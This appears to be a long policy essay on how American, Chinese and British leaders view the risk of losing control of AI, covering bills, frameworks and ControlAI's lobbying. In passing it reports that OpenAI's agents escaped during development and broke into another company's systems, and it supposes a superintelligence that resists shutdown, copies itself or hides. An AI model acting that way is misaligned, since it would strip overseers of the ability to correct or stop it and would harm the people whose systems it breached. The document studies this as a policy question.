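The first item is probably the administration's clearest statement about controlling AI systems themselves. It uses the researchers' word, "alignment", and describes fairly precisely what OpenAI's agents failed to do in July. However, nothing in these milestones would stop a company from building a more powerful model, even if its auditor thought the current one was out of control.

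On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force. Vance and Bessent are also members, as Carter reported. Trump said at the time that the group would coordinate the government's efforts so that America kept leading the world in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult religious organisations, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

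The task force's stated purpose was to keep America ahead, but it soon took up the question of control. In mid-October it told companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If companies comply, the president's advisers will no longer depend on leaks and press coverage to learn about incidents. Clayton may also be a good person to receive the reports, since the intelligence services in Yarhi-Milo's cases paid more attention to capabilities than political leaders did.

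None of this required the government to give up something it wanted, but the third stage would. The day after Trump signed the accord, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

### Members of Congress who fear loss of control

Some members of Congress have spoken much more plainly than the president, and *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects many of their statements. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI risk by talking about "doomsday scenarios" and the push to build a "digital god". In September 2024 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told a hearing that AI as smart as humans was "very far from science fiction" and would be able to deceive people. Congress passed no law to limit advanced AI after either event.

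More members of Congress voiced concern in the summer of 2025, at the hearing on competition with China where Beall testified. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" and asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of it. Her Democratic colleague Raja Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, until "we know it's safe". They could more easily have talked only about winning at that hearing, so their remarks are better evidence of what they believe than most speeches about AI.

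Republicans have also raised the danger. In June 2025 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. She was objecting to a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, so she may have cared more about states' rights than about superintelligence. She left Congress in January 2026. Senator Hawley is a more important example because he has pursued the subject longer and has written legislation about it.

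Senator Sanders has moved from repeating a warning about AI to acting on it. In July 2025 he told the website Gizmodo that he had just spoken to an expert, one of several who feared that people "will not be able to control the technology". By September 2026 he was appearing with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, to campaign for human control of AI. The two men agree on little else, so their concern is harder to explain as party politics. Sanders and Representative Casar have since proposed a ban on superintelligence.

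In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, also called for a ban. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. According to VOA, Ansari wrote that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", and that this "can't wait until 2027". Republicans control both houses until January, so a law before then would need their support. Their Speaker, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium in September because "China will overlap us", and warned that emergency legislation would lose the race.

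The main bills take quite different approaches:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Hawley and Blumenthal | Make developers put advanced systems through a government testing programme before release | Loss of control, among others |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | A Democrat and a Republican in the House | Ensure that people can shut AI systems down | Loss of control |
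| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | Sanders and Casar | Ban the development of superintelligence | Loss of control |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act and Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (June 2026) | Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat | Preserve human judgment, accountability and skills in warfare | Military misuse and error |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

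The Kill Switch Act addresses loss of control in the strict sense. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who supports it, said that humans "must be able to turn off all AI models and agents". A company can probably meet that requirement for the models it sells today, but it would be much harder to guarantee for a superintelligence, which might foresee and prevent an attempt to switch it off. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require a company to show officials what it had built before releasing it. But a system could also escape during development, as OpenAI's agents did, and only the ban would stop companies from trying to build a superintelligence.

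### Did AI matter in the midterms?

Republican candidates spent the autumn trying to look concerned about AI, and Trump's posts made that harder, according to Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*. Voters made their unfavourable view of the technology clear in the elections, according to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reported that the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025, amid investors' fears that a Democratic Congress would tighten the rules on AI and slow the building of data centres.

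Trump blamed the election results on weak candidates, the war with Iran and petrol prices, and he didn't dispute Vance's view that the war was the reason, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). People who opposed data centres often worried about electricity and water, so even a vote against the AI industry was not necessarily a vote about loss of control. The elections are therefore poor evidence that Americans punished Trump for ignoring the danger of losing control, although he may still have decided it was unwise to keep calling the danger a hoax.

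From January the Democrats will be able to hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies. Passing a law will be harder, because Trump can veto it and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reports that O'Reilly, a conservative commentator, said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed AI regulation. But O'Reilly was giving his own opinion, and he also said that Trump was "not scared" of AI and worried more about China using it to dominate the world. When Douthat asked Trump what one thing he would like to work on with Democrats, Trump chose immigration.

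### Growing concern, or the same race?

Trump's statements since September may reflect a gradual change of mind. He first spoke of a "hoax", then accepted guardrails in early November, and two weeks later wanted "moderate regulations" together with China. His officials then gave companies dates for putting safety controls in place. Even if he said some of this for political reasons, it could matter, because Republicans in Congress can now support AI rules without contradicting their president.

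The trend looks weaker from an earlier starting point. In Ireland, before the "hoax" posts, Trump was already saying that guardrails were possible and that America had to win. In 2024, he was telling people to be careful and to "watch" AI. So in November he seems to have returned to an earlier position, and an election defeat explains that more simply than a new fear of superintelligence does.

Staying ahead of China still seems to be the policy. Trump attached a condition about China or the economy almost every time he accepted the idea of regulation. Bessent treated the danger from AI as another reason to build it. The government has used its binding powers for chip controls, cybersecurity and the fight against state laws, but has left the control of AI systems to a voluntary accord.

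Still, a government that cared only about speed would have little reason to want reports of rogue behaviour or promises about alignment. The administration has probably become more worried about AI agents breaking into computer systems, because it has seen them do it. That is a much narrower worry than a superintelligence escaping and threatening the government itself, and nothing Trump has said shows that he believes this could happen. So his administration has taken some weak steps towards the fourth stage without the president reaching the second. If a company misses the accord's first deadline on 31 December, the White House's response will show how much it cares about even the narrower danger.

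## What do Chinese leaders believe now?

Xi Jinping talks about keeping AI under control much more readily than Trump does. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had said much the same in Shanghai in July and at the White House in September. But he also wants China to lead in AI, and in September his foreign ministry attacked the best-known recent proposal for slowing AI down.

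Outsiders have to judge Xi's beliefs mostly from published texts, because the party's senior leaders discuss AI in private and the public usually gets an edited summary. Officials also tend to repeat Xi's phrases, so hearing ten of them call for human control is not much more informative than hearing one.

### Xi's words since 2025

In April 2025 the Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mainly about development. Xi wanted China to "win superiority" in AI through breakthroughs in basic theory and to master high-end chips. He also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks", which the summary does not specify, and asked for new laws and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency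 response.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released that July, was aimed at foreign governments but started from a similar position. Its text, published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as a driving force of industrial change and an "international public good that benefits mankind".

Xi became more specific in 2026. In January, speaking about future industries in general, he told the Politburo that China should prepare for new risks such as technology slipping out of control, ethical failures and data abuse, according to the text in the party journal *Qiushi*. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

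Nine days later Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that as AI advances at "staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official bilingual text). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

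The January and July speeches are better evidence of what Xi believes than his remarks to Trump, because talking about human control in Washington makes China look responsible and he had less need to impress his own Politburo. An unnamed American official also told the Los Angeles Times (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026) that people in China were increasingly worried about whether either government could contain the technology. This account is second-hand, and American officials preparing for talks had reason to describe China as receptive.

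Xi gave up nothing by making these statements, however, because no powerful group in China objects to the idea that AI should be controllable. The statements show that he has heard of loss of control, the first of the five stages, and suggest he may have reached the second.

### What "controllable" means

Chinese officials have called for "controllable" technology for years, and they have often meant something other than a machine that obeys its operators. Arcesati points out that the word can refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for Chinese technology. Four phrases are easy to confuse:

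| Phrase | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Autonomously controllable" (自主可控) | China can make and run the technology without depending on foreigners | Xi on chips and software, April 2025 |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | A general standard that can cover security, dependable behaviour and political content | Xi on AI, April 2025 |
| "Under human control" (处于人类控制之下) | People keep the final say, over weapons or over AI in general | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 |
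| "Loss of control" (失控) | Something no longer runs as people intend, or people can no longer manage it | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 |

The first two phrases appear in the same summary of the April 2025 session. When Xi asked for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, he was worried about American suppliers. A superintelligence running entirely on Chinese chips would meet that requirement.

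Political control is most prominent in the rules that bind companies. Regulations from 2023 require public chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them from producing content that incites people to overthrow the state. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is controllable in this political sense, but it could still resist an attempt to shut it down.

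In September 2025, the phrase "under human control" still had a partly military meaning. The senior diplomat Ma Zhaoxu used it at the UN Security Council as he called for preventing autonomous lethal weapons, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. In Shanghai, Xi applied it to AI as a whole.

The last phrase is the closest to the subject, but it is still vague. 失控 ("loss of control") is an everyday word, and *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. The institute distinguishes two meanings, one in which a thing stops working according to rules or human wishes and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July fits the first meaning, but the strict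 definition of loss of control requires the second.

Arcesati doubts that Xi has the second in mind. She sees no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign AI safety researchers understand it. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the Shanghai speech, suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. She does find one possible hint of such worry in Xi's reference to "inherent" as well as "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design.

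But Xi's two adjectives resemble categories that Chinese technical officials were already using. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes their 2024 scheme, in which the inherent risks included biased data and leaks of personal information. The secondary, or derivative, risks included AI developing self-awareness beyond human control, along with job losses and students relying too heavily on AI. If Xi was borrowing from this scheme, his words covered runaway AI, but only as one item in a long list of mostly ordinary risks.

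### The documents and the duties

The scheme comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260 is a committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, and writes many of China's technical standards for AI. A second version followed in September 2025. It covers the possibility that an AI could copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humanity for control, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. That is the researchers' worst case, and it goes well beyond anything in the White House accord.

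*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examines the second version. Its drafters want people to make the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and they suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the second version makes existential risks a policy consideration.

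Sheehan and Singer think the framework was written mainly for people in China. The government released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than during the UN General Assembly the following week. Chinese standards bodies had already begun turning the first version into technical standards, and experts from companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework. These details make it harder to dismiss the framework as diplomacy, but it is better evidence of what China's technical experts believe than of what Xi believes.

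The framework does not bind anyone. A Chinese company that trained a model without a circuit breaker would break no rule by ignoring it. Its main effect so far has been to start work on standards:

- In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force.
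- Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The grade would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. There are five levels of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

A grading standard could eventually matter a great deal, because a regulator could attach duties to the top level. China often turns guidance into binding rules faster than the United States does. But a grade doesn't require a company to do anything until someone sets those duties.

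The binding law is more general. The AI article in an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in July that China still concentrates on the safety of applications and imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. But Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads Xi's Shanghai speech as a sign that the government will test more models before release and restrict what companies can put out. Like the American bill for testing before release, such rules would come too late if a system escaped during training.

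Some Chinese researchers have gone further than the government. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers loss of control and sets "red lines" at which developers should suspend their work.

Official Chinese papers therefore describe loss of control in some detail, but China apparently imposes no binding duty aimed specifically at preventing it. By the fourth stage's standard, the Chinese government has done about as little as the US government.

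### Superintelligence or applications?

Many specialists who read Chinese sources think Beijing cares more about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices than about building superintelligence, though American advocates of racing often assume that China is racing too. A government that isn't trying to build superintelligence would give up less by agreeing with other governments not to build it.

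Xi's words mostly support the specialists. The title of the April 2025 summary includes an instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications". In August 2025 the government launched AI Plus, a plan to use AI across the economy. In Shanghai Xi talked about modernising industries, training people from developing countries and giving 30 countries an AI system that warns of bad weather. He asked how humans should get along with "thinking machines", but never mentioned superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, described safety as a core to be built into the "flywheel" of development, which suggests it sees safety as part of engineering a long-lived product.

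Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence at the company's cloud computing conference. He said that artificial general intelligence was certain to arrive and was only a starting point. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Wu may have exaggerated, since Alibaba sells computing power. But Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and the final stage of his roadmap is the one that worries safety researchers most.

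Chinese models are also getting better. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai, and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks, according to the translator's introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. American officials accuse Moonshot of copying from leading American models, but China's Ministry of Commerce denies it.

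One possible explanation for all this is that the government wants applications while the companies want superintelligence. Even then, the government can bring superintelligence closer without wanting it, by supporting those companies. In April 2025 Xi also called for breakthroughs in basic theory and for concentrating the nation's resources on AI, and both would help Alibaba with its roadmap.

China's emphasis on applications may also be partly a result of American chip controls. A country that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to get as much as it can out of the models it already has. If the shortage ended, Beijing might turn out to want AGI, as Silicon Valley does. The Tsinghua institute's June 2026 collection includes an essay comparing the two countries' "different roads to AGI", a title that presupposes China is pursuing it.

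Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which is the strongest evidence against a secret race. A state hoping for a decisive military advantage would be unlikely to let its rival download them. Schaefer thinks the government sees open models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and in Shanghai Xi recommitted to openness. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some models. Restrictions could mean that officials had become more worried about safety, wanted to stop know-how leaking abroad, or had started to race.

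### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and argued that Washington should keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Asked about the essay two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China.

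Readers in Beijing had good reason to see it that way. Amodei was asking China to slow down while the United States kept its lead, and he wanted to preserve the controls that helped maintain that lead. His request also came a few days after three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly.

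But if Beijing took the essay as a statement of American policy, it was wrong, since Trump denounced calls for a slowdown the same day Guo spoke.

Guo objected to how Amodei talked about China and did not discuss the pace of development, although his answer is often described as a rejection of slowing down. His complaint about "vicious competition" is also compatible with a slower race. So we can't infer from his answer how China would respond to a halt that treated both countries alike. When Trump ruled out limits before the Washington summit, he claimed that this was "China's position also". In his public remarks that day, Xi neither confirmed this nor proposed any particular limit.

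Xi's Shanghai speech is a better guide to what he would ask for in return. Right after saying that AI must stay under human control, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls. He apparently sees safety and access to technology as part of the same subject, so an American proposal that dealt only with safety would probably look incomplete to him.

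The chip dispute is also a reason not to read too much into Xi's warmth in November. Washington had tightened its chip controls a few days before the Shenzhen summit. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new controls. Promising to cooperate on AI required little of China and might have helped it do that.

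### A party that fears losing control

The Chinese Communist Party arguably has more reason to fear superintelligence than other governments do. It tries to prevent any rival centre of power, and a machine that nobody can control would be the most powerful rival it had ever faced. Sheehan and Singer say the party fears, among other things, that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's".

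The party has also been willing to accept economic losses to keep control. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. It would have been the largest initial public offering in history. If the president can stop a share sale of that size, he can presumably stop an AI training run.

However, Jack Ma is a person, and the party has spent decades learning to control people by registering, watching and punishing them. Some participants at the Shanghai conference discussed treating machines similarly. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard them ask whether humanoid robots should have identity cards, so that someone could monitor them from manufacture to disposal. This might work for robots, but a superintelligence could copy itself or hide. Leaders who have controlled a billion people and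 the internet may be too confident that they can control superintelligence as well.

The party's preoccupation with control makes an uncontrolled superintelligence frightening to it, but also makes AI it can control more attractive. A system that reads every message and predicts every protest would be worth more to Xi than to a leader who has to win elections. It is hard to say whether the fear or the attraction is stronger.

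The opposing argument is that China has the most to gain from continuing because it is behind, like the trailing side in Roussel and colleagues' model of a short pause. A long halt might suit China better, because China could keep the applications that Xi talks about most.

Lu's account of recent years doesn't fully fit either argument. She says Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Perhaps they find the danger easier to believe in now that Chinese companies could cause it. Lu also suggests a less flattering explanation. China wants to sell its AI abroad and lead AI governance, and foreign customers and governments expect it to share their concerns.

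In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Xi's rhetoric has moved since then, but for now they still look right about practice. A better test of his beliefs would be a decision that hurt China's own AI industry, such as ordering Alibaba or Moonshot to delay a model because nobody could show that it would stay under control. The order would be especially persuasive if no summit was approaching.

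## Who persuades leaders, and what has worked?

Nobody can yet show that a scientist, a company head or a campaigner has made Trump or Xi afraid of superintelligence. The evidence is better for less powerful politicians, especially in Britain. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance beyond human control. Several kinds of people had been trying to persuade British politicians, often at the same time, so it is hard to tell whose efforts worked.

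### Scientists

Hundreds of researchers and company heads signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and campaigners have used it ever since to get a hearing. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes doing this as an adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. She expected politicians to ask why they should believe her if she just claimed that AI could wipe out humanity, so she first showed them that the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She found that they then paid attention to her explanation, though this was her impression and she did not test the two openings against each other.

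The statement achieved much less on its own. When ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Even Lieu was not ready to legislate. In 2023 he had said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that a year later he told Politico that fear was not enough, and that he needed to know "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". By autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, he was supporting the AI Kill Switch Act. Scientists may have got his attention, but he apparently needed to know of a specific harm before he would back a law.

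The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for a prohibition, and more than 130,000 people have signed it. Its supporters range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, so politicians in either American party can find a signatory they trust. It also gives lawmakers who already want a halt something to cite. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the British peer Lord Hunt, begins with the statement, then adds warnings from the head of MI5, the government's AI Security Institute and several company heads.

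Hinton briefed members of Congress in September 2026. Two months later, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported his warning that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Senator Sanders cites Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. But by then Sanders had been repeating experts' warnings for more than a year, so Hinton probably strengthened Sanders's case without changing his mind.

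Scientists may matter even more in China, where campaigners can't lobby openly against government policy. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed the October 2025 statement. Xi had praised him in a personal letter in 2024, and few foreign campaigners could hope for such standing. It isn't publicly known whether Yao has discussed superintelligence with Xi.

Burnham relied on scientists inside his government. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute tests advanced models, has nothing to sell, and can answer a minister's questions in private. Its American counterpart has about an eighth of the budget. Events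 may have helped the scientists here too. Burnham told the same committee that a cyberattack using AI tools had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions.

### Warnings from the people who build it

Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's essay called for slower development. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei asked countries to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models for loss of control, and ways for states to check each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating*.

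Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council that governments could not ignore the company heads "because they are right". The United States again rejected global governance, as Trump had the day before, so the testimony evidently did not persuade his government.

Some British parliamentarians told García Martínez that the company heads had a conflict of interest, and that they were exaggerating AI's power in their warnings in order to attract investment. She thought the concern was fair and answered it by pointing to people who had lost money by speaking out. Hinton had left Google, and some employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars.

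Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, was a later example. He resigned in September 2026, saying that people building superintelligence "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, claims that this alerted lawmakers around the world to the risk. Miotti runs ControlAI, so he has an interest in saying so.

Company heads who keep building AI also have to explain why. According to Miotti, Vice President Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Companies usually answer that their rivals would carry on if they stopped. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio told the Security Council not to accept this answer, because the race is "the product of choices". Altman partly agreed, saying that companies had slowed down on their own before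 and would do so again.

Endorsements from competitors gave Amodei's essay one advantage over earlier warnings. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that politicians can no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry. That is true, but a suspicious politician might wonder whether the leading companies wanted to slow down together and keep newcomers out.

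In late November Alexandr Wang of Meta went further than most executives. He wrote that superintelligence was "arriving", criticised colleagues who treated it as inevitable and thought the only problem was building it safely, and called for the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model is better evidence of sincerity than the essay. Wang cited the delay in a separate post defending Meta's record, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

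Sanders had wanted a ban for months, and the essay gave him another source to cite. There is little sign that it persuaded anyone who had been dismissive.

The Labour MP Darren Jones argued that governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings are sincere, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. If the warnings are honest, the danger is serious. If they are a sales pitch, the companies are willing to mislead the public about safety, which is also a reason to have someone else check their products. This is a good argument for inspections and audits, but it can't justify a moratorium, which makes sense only if the danger is real.

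### Briefing parliamentarians one at a time

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it started. Its advisers wrote to strangers, kept following up until they got an answer, and offered a 45-minute briefing. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14.

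Most of the politicians knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. One assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. A staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. So García Martínez avoided jargon and used lines that a politician could repeat to a constituent, such as "AI is grown, not built". This means that engineers train a model rather than write its inner workings, which they don't fully understand.

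At the end she asked each politician to support a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction from AI, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI by law. Some politicians signed, although staffers and MPs had warned her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". This suggests that political advisers can be too pessimistic about what politicians will say in public.

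The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. Once there were 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join when they recognised names they trusted. About a third of the politicians she briefed had signed by May 2025. A year later nearly half had signed, and there were 125 supporters in total, although the group had only about three people working on the British Parliament.

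lgonza and a co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns and judged it one of the fastest and cheapest. They are members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft, both of which they disclose. Here are three of their comparisons:

| Campaign | What it asked for | Support | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians, including 32 outside Westminster | 16 months |
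| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

The comparison slightly overstates ControlAI's success. Its 93 supporters at Westminster were split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. The People's Pledge won roughly twice as many MPs in less time, but it had a popular cause and sympathetic newspapers, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began. The Big Ask got a law passed, which ControlAI has not yet done.

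The signatures did lead to further action. Peers debated superintelligence twice, and in March 2026 a group of MPs proposed giving ministers power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the relevant human authorities. Defining it by capability avoids having to measure intelligence, but someone would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it.

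More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law even when ministers don't oppose them. In November the Welsh MP Ben Lake was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

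Anyone can check who signed, but ControlAI's claim that it caused the signatures calls for more caution, because ControlAI has an interest in looking successful. Politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation. AI was also improving and causing visible harm throughout the campaign, as García Martínez acknowledges. ControlAI could get much better evidence in a country where it is just starting by briefing a randomly chosen half of the legislature and comparing the two halves before briefing the rest. It might be reluctant to make the other half wait, since it thinks extinction may be close.

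It is also hard to tell from a signature how firmly someone believes in the danger. The statement mostly reports what experts have said, and a politician might want the regulation it proposes for other reasons. Fewer parliamentarians have made the harder commitment of supporting a ban.

ControlAI is trying to repeat its British results in other countries. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) calls Britain a "proof of concept". In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held several hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, over a similar period, its small team briefed only 18 members of Congress in person, along with staff from more than 90 offices. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, based in London, but most leading developers are in the United States or China. ControlAI's plan is for enough countries to treat superintelligence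 like nuclear proliferation and put pressure on the rest. That would be very hard if neither the United States nor China joined.

### Lobbying against restrictions

Technology companies in Britain concentrate on ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one meeting with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. Ministers therefore hear far more from the AI industry than from people worried about AI. The meetings don't show that anyone argued against safety, because ministers have good reasons to meet companies about investment or public services.

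Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 US federal lobbyists in 2024, according to figures García Martínez quotes, though many probably worked on taxes, competition or other subjects. She also reports that companies and investors were raising up to $200 million to unseat politicians who did not support AI development enough. They were raising it through two super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to one of them. His donations make it harder to know what OpenAI wants from politicians when its chief executive asks them for safeguards.

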